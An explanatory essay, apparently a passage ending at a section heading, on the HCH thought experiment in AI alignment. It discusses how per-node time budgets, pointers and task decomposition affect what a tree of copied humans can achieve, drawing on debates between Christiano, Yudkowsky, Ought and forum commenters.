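# How long each person thinks in an HCH tree: time budgets, capability and safety

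## What is an HCH tree, and what does a time budget limit?

HCH is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. In it, one person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and is recursive, like the procedure. Paul Christiano (2018) defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short text that first appeared in January 2016. He describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. Because each of them can ask several questions, the copies form a tree.

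Each copy working on one question is a node, and a question that one node passes to a new node is a subcall. People who write about HCH usually give each node a limited time to think, called its time budget and written t. Christiano's definition doesn't specify t, so it could be a minute, 15 minutes, a day or a week, and the resulting trees would be very different.

Christiano wanted a precise way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". Most people feel that what they would conclude after considering everything should count for more than their first reaction, but nobody can observe that conclusion. HCH replaces it with a definite procedure. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu (2018) described HCH as an attempt to capture what someone would think about a topic given arbitrarily long to think. Christiano acknowledged that the definition had plenty of problems, but he knew of nothing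 better.

HCH is also the idealised limit of iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training capable AI systems that stay aligned with their users. Rafael Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (2020) illustrates the steps with a person called Hannah. Engineers train a model to imitate Hannah's answers. The model is slightly worse than she is, but it answers in milliseconds questions that would take her hours. Hannah then works with the model's help, and the pair should do better than Hannah alone. The engineers train a second model to imitate the pair, give it to Hannah, and repeat the process. Each new model imitates Hannah consulting the previous model, which imitated Hannah consulting the one before, so with perfect imitation the latest model would behave like a tree of Hannahs. Real training falls short of that. A large enough tree could play perfect chess by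 searching every line of play, as Harth notes, but a model trained this way could not. The time budget, t, matters to the training because each model learns to imitate what Hannah does in that time.

### A question on its way down and back

Ought is a non-profit that set out to test this kind of delegated thinking with real people. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" as its worked example. Here is one way the work could go.

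Hugh, at the top, splits 351 × 5019 into three parts. He asks one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, and keeps the remaining 5019 for himself. The first copy, who doesn't know the original problem, asks a further copy for 3 × 5019, gets 15,057, adds two zeros to the end and replies 1,505,700. The second copy similarly asks for 5 × 5019 and replies 250,950. Hugh adds the two replies to his 5019 and answers 1,761,669, without ever seeing the intermediate result 15,057. The whole calculation uses five nodes on three levels.

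Breaking a question into smaller ones like this is called decomposition, and it works only if Hugh does it sensibly. Richard Kennaway, in a comment on Christiano's text, wondered how the recursion could ever end. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh will do the same, and so on forever. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail this way, but Hugh can make it a rule to answer whatever he can and split only what is too complicated. Vaniver gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that the first Hugh cannot prove but could if he had lemmas A, B and C. The Hugh who gets lemma A could prove it with three smaller lemmas, and the Hugh who gets the smallest of these writes out a proof. Each proof then goes back to the Hugh who asked for it. The tree may well prove the same lemma thousands of times, since Hughs in different branches cannot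 communicate.

Christiano conceded that when questions depend on one another in a circle, the definition of HCH does not give a single answer, even once the human is specified. Capping the number of nodes removes this problem because every branch then has to end.

### Time per node, subcalls, depth and total labour

Kennaway also suspected that even a working tree would only give Hugh the answer he would have reached unaided, but sooner. That might be true if Hugh had unlimited time. But if each node has a time budget t, the tree's total thinking time is many times the t that Hugh would have alone.

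In a later comment on the same text, Harth described HCH as a family of schemes, written HCH_{h,t}, where h is the person and t is the time each copy has to think. The notation leaves out the size of the tree because Harth takes the tree to be infinite. For a finite tree, three more numbers matter: how many subcalls each node makes, how many levels there are, and how much labour the whole tree takes.

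The commenter cousin_it asked about a case with every number filled in, namely one day per person, ten queries each and ten levels. If the person at the top counts as the first level, that makes about 1.1 billion nodes and some three million years of thinking, of which nobody does more than a day. (Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to somewhere near general relativity.)

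Total labour is at most n × t, where t is the time budget for each node and n is the call budget, the number of nodes that may work on a question, including everyone further down the tree. A thousand hours of labour is enough for 60,000 nodes at a minute each, 4,000 at fifteen minutes, 125 at an eight-hour day, or 25 at a forty-hour week. Shortening t can therefore mean two things. If n stays fixed, less work gets done overall, and the answers will very likely get worse. If total labour stays fixed, more people work on the problem but each sees less of it. The second comparison is more interesting, but arguments about short budgets often leave it unclear which one is meant.

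The same amount of work can also be organised in different ways. Ought describes a chain in which one person works on a problem and leaves written partial results for a successor, who does the same for the next person. Three people with fifteen minutes each do 45 minutes of work, whether they form a chain or one person has the other two as helpers. But in the chain the third person builds on everything the others chose to write down, while the two helpers know nothing of each other.

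The time budget also affects how wide and deep the tree should be. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a person with fifteen minutes and up to a hundred fast copies to delegate to, each with fifteen minutes of their own. Together, the copies can do about 25 hours of work, or roughly 2,500 hours if each has a hundred copies too, while only fifteen minutes pass for the person at the top. But if that person delegates a hundred tasks, they have only nine seconds per task to write the request and read the reply, with no time left to think. Someone who wants a hundred things done would do better to ask four or five copies, who pass the work on in turn. Short budgets therefore favour deep, narrow trees, and each extra level adds another chance for part of a question to be lost as it is passed on.

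### Why the clock has to stop

All of this assumes that a node's time does not run down while it waits for replies. If it did, a fifteen-minute budget would limit the tree's depth. If Hugh and each copy spent three minutes on a question before passing part of it on, the first copy would have to finish within Hugh's remaining twelve minutes and the next within nine, and the fifth level would have no time left to hand down. The tree could still grow wide, because Hugh could ask many copies at once. Ought makes the stronger claim that subcalls in real time would defeat the purpose of having them.

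The idealised tree avoids this problem by assumption. As Harth's guide explains, time freezes for a node when she asks a question and restarts when the answer arrives, so every reply seems instantaneous to her. Making the copies extremely fast, as in Ought's thought experiment, has the same effect. Either way, t measures thinking time and doesn't limit the wall-clock time the whole tree takes.

A person working with a fast AI model comes close to this ideal, but people working with other people do not. Ought considered three ways to deal with this problem.

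The simplest option is to pause the timer while the person waits for replies. But as Ought recognised, this breaks the time budget, because the person keeps thinking while they wait. Someone who waits two days for replies has had two days to think about the problem, even though the timer was paused.

Ought preferred to pause the timer and switch workers. One worker works on the question until the first subcall, another continues from the reply until the next subcall, and so on until someone sends the answer. Nobody gets extra time. Each switch loses whatever the departing worker had in mind but did not write down. Ought judged this loss probably acceptable as long as workers can add notes to the workspace, the page that holds the question, the notes and the replies so far.

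This change leaves each person much less time to think. If a node has fifteen minutes and four subcalls, five workers now share those minutes. They average three minutes each, and everyone after the first spends part of that time reading what the others left. Ought partly acknowledged this when it suggested no longer having one person take several actions over fifteen minutes, and starting instead with a setup in which a person has fifteen minutes to make a single change to a workspace.

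The last possibility is for the person to specify in advance how a simple program should combine the replies, and then stop. This works well for the multiplication, since the program only has to add the replies up. But it restricts people to what programmers call tail-recursive work, in which the one who delegates has nothing left to do once the subcalls return. Hugh could not look at a reply, find it odd and ask a different question. That is a serious limitation for anything less mechanical than arithmetic, because much of the skill in using other people's answers lies in deciding what to ask next.

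### The budgets people have assumed

Time budgets in the literature range from fifteen minutes to a few days, and each author had a particular use in mind.

The longest time budget comes from an earlier sketch of the idea, in which Christiano aimed to define a person's "considered judgment". The person has a few days per question, along with a computer, friends to talk to and the freedom to run experiments. Christiano allowed a few days because he thought that would be enough time to digest the answers that came back, while a few seconds would not.

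The one-day budget comes from cousin_it's question above, where cousin_it limited the tree's resources so that people could guess the hardest problem it might solve. Harth similarly asked whether there is any human whose tree would be superintelligent at t = 1 hour. Harth left the question open because the answer depends on whether hard questions decompose into easy ones.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) wrote that most of Christiano's posts seemed to portray the overseer, the human in iterated amplification, as someone who has "between 15 minutes and a day" to take in as much of the input as possible and try to be helpful. He contrasted this with low-bandwidth oversight, which restricts what the overseer may see.

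Ought gives the most definite reason for its time budget, fifteen minutes. In a talk about its main project, Ought (2018) explained that if a different person takes each workspace and nobody spends more than about fifteen minutes on one, no hidden state can build up over time. People have to write down anything they pass to the next step. This suited Ought, which wanted to record people's thinking in pieces explicit enough for a machine-learning system to imitate. Harth's guide uses the same figure for the bottom of the tree, where each question is one a smart human can answer in fifteen minutes.

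None of these authors defends the exact number against nearby ones, and the numbers don't all measure the same thing. Christiano's few days cover everything a person does about a question. Ought's fifteen minutes cover a node's whole visit in some passages and a single action in others, and in the talk an action should take "at most a few minutes". The tree's purpose also matters, because wanting it to define good judgment is a reason to allow more time, and wanting all the thinking written down is a reason to limit time strictly.

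### Pointers and second consultations

A short budget limits reading as well as thinking. A novel of 100,000 words takes nearly seven hours to read at an ordinary pace, so a fifteen-minute node asked why the protagonist crashed the car could read only about 4% of the book. A list of a million numbers to sort would also be too long to give to a node.

Ought deals with this through pointers. A pointer is a reference to data that a node can pass on without reading it. The question might arrive as "Why did the protagonist crash the car in #1?", where #1 stands for the book. The person can send #1 to other nodes unopened, or expand it. If the book is stored as a chain, expanding #1 shows the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. In the multiplication, a node could receive "What is 300 × #1?" and plan the whole calculation without learning that #1 is 5019. Answers can contain pointers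 too, so a node can return an essay that nobody in the tree has read from end to end.

With pointers and subcalls together, a tree of people who each work only briefly can carry out any computation that a computer can. For example, each person can perform one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by looking only at the current spot on the tape. Ought rightly concluded that if such a tree fails at a problem, it must be because people working in short stretches cannot come up with the program that would solve it, since the tree could run that program. On this view, a time budget restricts what the people in the tree can think of without restricting which computations the tree can carry out.

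In a stronger version of HCH, called strong HCH, a node can send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted, and the copy continues from where it stopped. Each further consultation gives the copy more time on the same problem, so t limits each consultation but sets no fixed limit on the copy's total thinking time.

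## Can many people thinking briefly match one person thinking for a long time?

The case that they can starts with people who take turns and leave each other notes. Ought writes a chain of three as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where x is the task and each H is a worker with fifteen minutes. A worker receives the task, the number of workers still to come, and the notes so far. The formula runs from the inside out, so the worker in the innermost brackets goes first. She has a blank page ("init") and two people after her, which means she can afford to explore. Suppose x is a geometry problem. She draws the figure, lists three approaches and shows that one of them fails. The next worker reads this, skips the dead end and gets halfway through a proof. The last worker sees that nobody follows, finishes the proof and writes the answer.

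Ought considers this much more powerful than a single visit, and that seems right. A chain of a thousand workers has 250 hours to think, sketch and revise, although nobody stays longer than fifteen minutes. Ought's one condition is that each worker must have time to read the old notes and write the new ones. Most of the disagreement about short budgets is about that condition.

Branching makes the condition easier to meet. A worker who needs a fact can ask a copy, whose subtree might work on the question for a thousand hours and send back one sentence. Some problems that look like a single act of thought can also be split up. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu splits progress on a hard mathematics problem into thinking up angles of attack and then trying each one, which produces new problems to split again. Thinking up angles can itself be split into looking at particular features of the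 problem and asking whether anything similar has come up before. This plausibly describes what mathematicians do, but it leaves open how good the angles will be if each person has only a few minutes to look for them.

### How long a line of reasoning can get

Even if nobody thinks for more than a day, a line of thought in the tree may run for much longer, depending on how people ask their questions.

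In cousin_it's tree, each person has one day and ten subcalls, and there are ten levels. If each person plans for a while, sends out all ten questions at once and then combines the replies, the longest chain of dependent thinking runs down through the ten levels and back up. That chain contains ten days of thinking, one from each level.

A person can also ask the ten questions one after another, and include in each question the notes returned from the previous one. If everyone does this, each person can build on work that anyone in the tree did earlier. The longest line of reasoning is then as long as the total labour, about three million years. For a tree with L levels and ten subcalls per node, the longest line is T(L) = t + 10 × T(L − 1) when the subcalls run in sequence, with T(1) = t. When they run in parallel, it is T(L) = t + T(L − 1), which equals L × t.

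So a small t doesn't by itself limit how long a chain of reasoning can be. It limits how far one person can get before everything has to pass through notes. In the idealised tree, asking in sequence costs nothing extra, because a node's clock stops while it waits. It also helps with Vaniver's lemma, the one that thousands of branches might each prove for themselves, since the notes can carry the first proof along to later branches. (A real system that has to answer this afternoon couldn't work through a billion steps in sequence, of course.)

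### From one long thinker to an economy

Zhu uses the chain to argue that a tree could do the cognitive labour of an economy the size of the American one. A tree can imitate one person thinking for a long time, because one node can make partial progress and pass it to another. If so, it can also imitate a team of such people, by working out what each member would do next and passing on their messages. As far as its thinking goes, a company is a team of teams of teams, so the tree can imitate any company, or several companies that deal with each other.

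The amount of labour isn't the obstacle. The 1.1 billion person-days in cousin_it's tree equal about seven working days for the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, and one more level would bring that to about seventy.

Going from one person to a team is also fairly safe, because colleagues mostly communicate through talk and documents, which a tree can pass along. The argument depends mainly on the claim that a tree can imitate a single person. An employee who comes in on Tuesday remembers Monday, knows the customers and has a sense of which of her ideas were promising. The node that plays her on Tuesday has only Monday's notes. For the imitation to work, everything that matters must fit into notes that one node can write and the next can read within t, with time left over for Tuesday's work. At an ordinary reading speed, a node that spends half its time reading takes in about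 120 words if t is a minute, and nearly 300,000 if t is a forty-hour week. Pointers help with reference material that she can look up when she needs it, but not with what she must have in mind all at once, and some of what she knows is skill that she couldn't write down.

Zhu seems to have recognized this difficulty. In the FAQ, Zhu also considers how the HCH of someone who doesn't know calculus would work out how to build a rocket. Zhu thought this would be hard for a basic tree but possible for strong HCH, which in the FAQ's version also gives nodes a shared external memory. People would then add to a body of knowledge that none of them holds, like ants in a colony. Zhu admitted being somewhat confused about the details.

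But the engineers who build rockets at companies didn't always know calculus either. They learned it because they had years to do so. If a basic tree can imitate anyone thinking for a long time, it can imitate someone who learns calculus and then works for a rocket company, so the problem shouldn't arise. Zhu finds the problem hard, which suggests that the first step of the emulation argument is much less secure than it looks.

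### Any computation, one step at a time

In one sense, the time each person thinks, t, hardly matters. Ought pointed out that a tree with pointers can run any program if each person performs one step of a Turing machine. A minute is plenty of time for a step, and the person doesn't need to know what the program is for. So a tree of one-minute nodes can run any program if it has enough nodes.

Matching one person who thinks for a long time may take an enormous number of people. If every person in cousin_it's tree performed one step, together they would do about as much as a laptop does in a second. Somebody also has to find a program worth running. In principle, a tree can play Go by searching through possible moves, which is why Zhu calls the game "fairly straightforward" for HCH. But Go has around 10^170 legal positions, so a tree that relied on exhaustive search would never finish.

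In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't see how agents who live for a day would do advanced mathematics together, unless each of them in effect acted as an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. A tree of such dogs would also be computationally universal, so universality can't be the reason to expect good work from a tree of people.

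### Two billion years of reflection

Zhu also uses "universal" in a more demanding sense. On this view, every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller, easier ones, so anyone above some threshold of intelligence can reach any insight if they reflect for long enough. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks chimpanzees fall below the threshold and most humans past some level of intelligence are above it.

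Zhu considers whether someone with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s after mathematicians had tried for more than 350 years. Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could prove it in 2,000 years, since people with lower IQs made most of the progress in mathematics. Zhu also supposes that someone at 160 could match one year's progress by someone at 180 in 100 years, and that the same ratio holds between 140 and 160 and between 120 and 140. Someone at 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

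A tree could easily supply this much labour. If each person works for a day and makes ten subcalls, a tree with thirteen levels, only three more than cousin_it's, supplies about three billion years of labour.

The steps are shakier. The 2,000-year figure compares one person with a whole profession. Most of the progress in mathematics was made by thousands of people who had teachers, rivals and correspondents, so a lone genius might need far longer. This alone wouldn't refute the argument, which only requires the total to be finite. The exchange rates are a bigger problem, because nothing in the argument shows that they are finite. If the rate stayed at 100 to 1 at lower IQs, someone with an IQ of 40 would also find the proof, in 2 × 10^17 years. Christiano's view about chimpanzees implies that the rate becomes infinite somewhere. The argument works only if that point is below an IQ of 120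 for every idea the proof requires, and Zhu gives no evidence for this beyond the intuitive appeal of each step.

The calculation also has a gap on the question of time budgets, because it doesn't include t. It concerns people who reflect for a century at a stretch and remember what they were doing. Anyone who applies it to a tree of fifteen-minute nodes must already assume that a chain of notes can replace a long memory.

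*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises the worry that some insights may not be able to be broken down into smaller ones that anyone can spell out. The post is about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results and credited many of them to visions from a goddess. In one story, he is given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on) that solved the puzzle for a whole class of streets. He explained that the answer was obviously a continued fraction, and the only question was which one.

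A tree of people with short time budgets could solve the puzzle as stated. A little algebra turns the condition into x² = n(n + 1)/2. Hugh could then ask a separate copy to check each of the roughly 450 possible values of n to see whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square number. Each check takes a few minutes. One copy would report success, with n = 288 and x = 204. But nobody would have found the continued fraction, because someone would first have to suspect that they should look for one.

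The post grants that explicit reasoning is good enough to verify Ramanujan's results, as mathematicians have since done for most of them, but questions whether it could reproduce the intuitions that produced them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Challenges* suggested replacing creative insight in general with brute-force search, in which many people propose ideas and others evaluate them. If one person in a million would think of continued fractions, then a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of including the idea. This works when each person's chance is small, but not if the idea only occurs to people who have worked with such objects for years, because then a newcomer's chance in fifteen minutes may be practically zero. Copies of the same person also aren't independent, since they will tend to have the same idea when given the same question.

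### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano guessed that cousin_it's tree could get as far as general relativity if the model were strengthened by allowing pointers. He wrote that it depends on the human, that it's hard to know, and that most people aren't so optimistic.

An example shows why he wanted pointers. Suppose the person at the top uses her first subcall to invent the mathematics of change. That subtree has about 111 million nodes and 300,000 years of labour, and it might well produce a calculus textbook. The second subtree needs the textbook to work out the laws of motion, the third needs both, and so on. Without pointers, she would have to read all this material and copy it into the next question, ten times in one day. With pointers, she can read a summary and pass on the rest without reading it.

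Three million years is a lot of labour for the job. It took about 250 years to get from the invention of calculus to general relativity in 1915. Spread over that period, the tree's labour equals about 12,000 people working on nothing else. For most of that time, there were surely fewer active mathematicians and physicists than that. So if the tree fails, it is probably because of the one-day limit.

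In reply, cousin_it said that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano didn't answer in that thread.

Most people in the tree would have to do modest jobs. Nine-tenths of them are on the bottom level, where they have nobody to consult. They might check a formula on a special case, or rewrite a confusing page of notes. Many of these jobs need only a rule from the textbook, which a person can learn to apply in a day without being fluent in calculus. The work higher up is harder to imagine. Someone there has to read a summary of what others in the tree have learned about motion and geometry, and realise that gravity might come from curved space. Einstein, who had known calculus since his teens, needed eight years to get from the first clue, that a falling person doesn't feel their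 own weight, to the finished equations. Perhaps the tree has enough people to find the same path by trying thousands of wrong ones, but each person judging whether a path is promising would have known no calculus at the start of that day.

Yudkowsky similarly asked Christiano how a system of smart agents would invent Hessian-free optimization if each started with only arithmetic and could understand algebra by the end of its one day. Hessian-free optimization trains neural networks using information about curvature, without writing out the huge table of second derivatives that describes it. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday picture that explains it well enough to use, whereas thinking of acceleration helps people partly understand second derivatives. He ruled out the answer that the agents blindly run an intelligent program.

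Christiano replied that the way to settle it was to run experiments, though not with that example, and that he thought amplification could do things that looked even harder to him. He agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long, but he didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expects even humans with only a short time to converge eventually on good enough answers. Yudkowsky doubted this, and the two disagree more about how long each person has to think than about how many people there are. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do well, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

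### A week each or ten minutes each

In the comments on the same post, one commenter doubted that HCH could do what a first-rate scientist does in a year, which is to accumulate new knowledge and make discoveries that build on it. Another asked whether the first really thought that 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week, one after another, couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year.

The sceptic found it plausible that large teams of people with a week each could reproduce any intellectual progress humans are capable of, but was much less confident about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. The sceptic thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't match a single scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" who carry out steps of a program without understanding it.

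The amount of labour clearly doesn't explain this, since a trillion ten-minute stretches come to about 19 million years, ten thousand times as much as 100,000 weeks. The sceptic's reason was that someone with a week might need a day or two to absorb a summary of everything the others had found, and could then hold it in mind while trying to add to it, which someone with thirty minutes could not do. The sceptic hadn't thought carefully about the exact threshold and was ready to revise it.

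The other commenter replied that nobody needs to hold it all, because the tree can divide up the knowledge as well as the work. It can pass around an object like "the theory that satisfies constraints A and B", with one person spelling out A and another B. This works well for testing an idea, because Hugh can ask one copy whether the idea satisfies A, ask another about B, and combine their replies in seconds. Coming up with an idea that satisfies both is harder. People who see only A will propose things that fail B, and with fifty constraints, almost every proposal will fail. Sometimes people can satisfy the constraints one at a time and repair whatever breaks. When they can't, somebody probably has to think about a large part of the theory at once, and ten minutes is very little time for that.

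### House-hunting and a weaker claim

In 2021, several alignment researchers argued online about whether HCH should be compared to one person thinking for a long time. A critic said HCH is more like an infinite bureaucracy in which nobody thinks for long, and asked where anyone got the idea that it would have the same benefits as a single long thinker.

A defender of the comparison gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. There are hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety, price and whether one can walk to the shops. One person with enough time could look into all of them in turn. Many copies of that person could instead each check one feature of one neighbourhood. Other copies would combine these reports into an overall judgment of each neighbourhood, then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs,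 eliminating one from each pair until one was left.

Suppose there are 200 cities with 24 neighbourhoods each and 24 features to check per neighbourhood. That makes 115,200 checks, which at fifteen minutes each take 28,800 hours, or more than fourteen years of full-time work. Comparing the 4,800 neighbourhoods then takes thirteen rounds. No copy has to work for more than fifteen minutes, and the result might well be better than anything a person would manage in practice.

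The critic replied that this assumes problems factor, meaning they break into parts that people can work on separately, and the defender agreed. House-hunting factors unusually well, because the price in one town has little to do with the safety of another and the buyer can list the features in advance. Even so, people who look at houses for months often find out along the way what they care about. For example, they realise after the twentieth viewing that they mind traffic noise much more than they had thought. A copy who spends fifteen minutes on crime figures for one neighbourhood won't realise this, and the copies who compare neighbourhoods will keep using the original list.

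Christiano, who also took part, wrote that if all goes well, one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time, but that nobody knows whether all will go well. He added that it isn't clear what it would mean for a human to think for 10,000 years, and that HCH is one way to make the idea precise.

Another participant proposed giving up the literal comparison, since for safety it would be enough if a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert. For example, a business owner who needs a contract but knows little law could presumably write one as good as an expert's after studying the relevant law for a year. The hope is that a huge team of copies of the owner, say 2^100, could do as well without any of them studying for a year. The critic found this version more sensible, because long thinking is only one way of becoming capable, and talk of "a human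 thinking for a long time" wrongly suggests that HCH has the same structure.

The weaker claim is easier to test, since one can compare the tree's contract with the expert's without considering how either was produced. It also lets the tree use methods that no single person would choose, such as checking every clause against every relevant case. But the tree still needs good notes. The expert knows which clause is missing from a draft because she has seen similar deals go wrong, while a copy of the owner with fifteen minutes would have to learn that from another copy's notes.

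## What is lost when nobody in the tree can think for long?

A person in the tree who has a time budget of t and spends r of it learning from someone else's notes has only t − r left to add anything of their own. This reading overhead, r, matters much more if it grows as the work goes on.

Reading time doesn't grow along a chain of workers if each one deletes as much from the notes as they write. If the notes always take ten minutes to read, a worker with thirty minutes has two-thirds of their time left, and one with an eight-hour day has 98%. A worker with ten minutes has no time left after reading, so a chain of such workers achieves nothing, however long it is.

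If the notes get longer as the work advances, each new worker has less time left to add to it. We can measure progress by the hours that one person who forgot nothing would have needed to make it. If reading up on each hour of progress takes c hours, then after K hours of progress the next worker spends cK hours of the time budget t reading and has t − cK left. When K reaches t/c, reading takes up the whole budget and progress stops.

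If c = 1/10, an hour's work takes six minutes to absorb. When each worker has 30 minutes, the first has nothing to read and makes 30 minutes of progress. The second reads for 3 minutes and adds 27. The third reads for 5.7 minutes and adds 24.3. After 22 workers, the chain has made about four and a half hours of progress, and it will never get past five hours, however many more people join.

| Time budget | Ceiling if c = 1/10 | Ceiling if c = 1/100 | c needed for a ceiling of 2,000 hours |
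|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 50 hours | 1/4,000 |
| Eight-hour day | 80 hours | 800 hours | 1/250 |
| Forty-hour week | 400 hours | 4,000 hours | 1/50 |

The last column represents a scientist's working year, roughly 2,000 hours. To match that year, people with a week each must read up on earlier work fifty times faster than someone could do that work, and people with half an hour each must do so 4,000 times faster. These figures only illustrate the argument, because nobody has measured c in anything like an HCH tree and the calculation assumes a single chain in which every worker needs to know everything.

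A ratio of 4,000 is more plausible than it sounds. A person can read about 7,200 words in half an hour, roughly the length of a research paper, and many scientists could fit a year's findings into one paper. But a reader who knows the findings may still be unable to take the next step, because the paper leaves out most of the failed attempts and the reasons for trying this approach. So c may be large for someone who has to improve a formula, even though it is tiny for someone who only has to use it.

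### Alchemists who run out of life

The same ceiling appears in a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, Slate Star Codex's *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017). A king's envoy asks a guild of alchemists to interrupt their studies for a few weeks and save a dying prince. They refuse, because each alchemist must master all earlier work before adding to it, and by now that takes nearly a lifetime. If people live for 70 years and learn ten times as fast as they discover, the total approaches 700 years of research but never gets there. The hundredth alchemist in the line would have about a day left for research. (The story gets the third generation wrong by ten years, but the limit is correct.)

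The envoy and the alchemist agree that architecture doesn't work like this. An architect can make discoveries without knowing the whole field, and one can study walls while another studies windows. Better textbooks help too. An editor who halved the reading time would raise the ceiling to 1,400 years, but editors can only improve what they have had time to understand.

In an HCH tree, Hugh can have copies edit his notes without using up his own time. But a copy with thirty minutes can only rewrite notes that take less than thirty minutes to read. Long notes have to be split among many editors, with a few pages each, and other editors then shorten the shortened versions. This should work well for a list of results, but it is bad for noticing that a remark on page 3 makes the argument on page 200 unnecessary, because no editor has seen both pages.

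Hugh's copies have one large advantage over the alchemists, who start as children. Each copy already knows everything Hugh knew, so only what the tree has discovered since then counts towards the ceiling. If Hugh is a trained physicist, every copy starts with some twenty years of education. Yudkowsky's test is about the hardest case possible, because its agents know only arithmetic.

The story came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. The sceptic, who trusted scientists who had a week each but not scientists who had ten minutes each, thought that people in an HCH tree were in much the same position as the alchemists. Shrinking their "thought-lifespans" from about 30 years to about 30 minutes would constrain them far more. The sceptic allowed a day or two of the week for reading, which would have to cover perhaps decades or centuries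 of human reasoning.

That is a much better ratio than the alchemists had. If eight hours of reading cover twenty years of one person's work, people can catch up on work 5,000 times faster than it was done. A chain of week-long nodes could then reach 200,000 hours, or a century of work. But at the same ratio, even half-hour nodes would reach 2,500 hours, which is more than a scientist works in a year. So if reading time simply grows with the amount of material, it's hard to be optimistic about week-long nodes and still be as pessimistic as the sceptic was about half-hour ones.

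The sceptic's view makes more sense if understanding takes some minimum amount of time. Someone who needs a working day to see how a theory fits together may understand nothing they could build on after half an hour, rather than a sixteenth of the theory. If so, nodes below some length are nearly useless for work on that theory, and those above it quickly become useful. Even a day or two seems optimistic, since students usually need years to reach the frontier of a science. It is plausible mainly if Hugh was already close to the frontier when he was copied.

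### Searches with a wide state

Another commenter could easily imagine a scientist who spends the whole week digesting what has happened so far and then vanishes, leaving a successor to do the same the next week. This commenter thought many searches have a "wide" state, meaning that the searcher has to keep in mind where they are, where they have been, and what they have concluded about where to go next.

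Some searches have a state that is easy to hand over. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient, keeps everything it needs in one table of numbers. One person can take the table, carry out one step and hand over the new table, and the next person doesn't have to know where it came from. Searching through moves in a board game also divides well if the lines of play are independent. Each person examines one position, asks others about the positions that could follow, and reports to whoever asked.

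But a Go player who looks at several lines usually learns something from one that applies to the others, such as that a group of stones in the corner is weaker than it seemed. The commenter imagined an improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that refined its intuition during a game as it considered each line. The commenter argued that copies who only report upwards couldn't do this, because what one copy learns from a line doesn't reach the copies studying other lines in different branches. The commenter suspected that the creative problems people most care about in science and engineering also involve this kind of learning.

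Christiano again answered that the tree can spread the knowledge over many copies, but he called it an open question whether that works.

How much is lost depends largely on how many parts of a theory interact at once. If the constraints in the fifty-constraint theory only ever conflict in pairs, 1,225 copies can check every pair, and each copy has very little to read. Checking every group of three would take 19,600 copies, which is still feasible. But dividing the constraints up doesn't help if the problem only becomes visible to someone who considers all fifty together. Christiano asked for examples of scientific understanding that many short-lived people couldn't divide among themselves and still use to answer a long-lived person's questions. The request is reasonable but hard to meet, because describing such an example precisely already involves starting to write the understanding down.

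Christiano was more confident about anything that people can state formally. Yudkowsky had suggested calculus as an example of knowledge that people couldn't share out. Christiano answered that copies can easily distribute formal statements among themselves, and that the role of intuition is to help people quickly reach conclusions they would reach slowly by following the formal rules.

This is right about checking a proof, since ten thousand copies can each check one line without knowing what the theorem is about. Finding the proof is much harder. Suppose it takes twenty steps and the rules allow ten moves at each step, which makes 10^20 sequences to try. A mathematician whose intuition rules out all but two moves at each step has only about a million to try. So "slowly" could mean longer than any tree of a realistic size could manage. Christiano doesn't require the tree itself to be fast,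 since in iterated amplification the trained model learns to take shortcuts. But then the argument depends on the model learning the right shortcuts, which is again a conjecture.

Christiano proposed that a copy who needs a lesson from another branch could run that entire branch again as a subcall. In principle this works whenever the branches don't depend on each other in a circle, but it can take a very large number of runs. Suppose there are ten branches, and each depends on the lessons of all the earlier ones. The second has to rerun the first. The third has to rerun the first and the second, and the second reruns the first again. Each branch takes twice as many runs as the one before it, so ten branches take 1,023 runs in total and thirty take more than a billion.

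Asking the same questions in sequence and passing on the notes would take only ten runs, but somebody would have to read the notes. Rerunning a branch doesn't avoid this entirely. It gets the lesson to the copy who needs it, but she still has to understand it within t.

Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as human transistors. He hoped to see good demonstrations within a year or two. When a commenter asked two years later whether any had appeared, he wrote that progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped on easier questions, which he thought faced basically the same problems. He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. He didn't conclude from the delay that the tasks can't be split, but he still lacked the demonstrations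 that would have supported his view.

### Skills that nobody can write down

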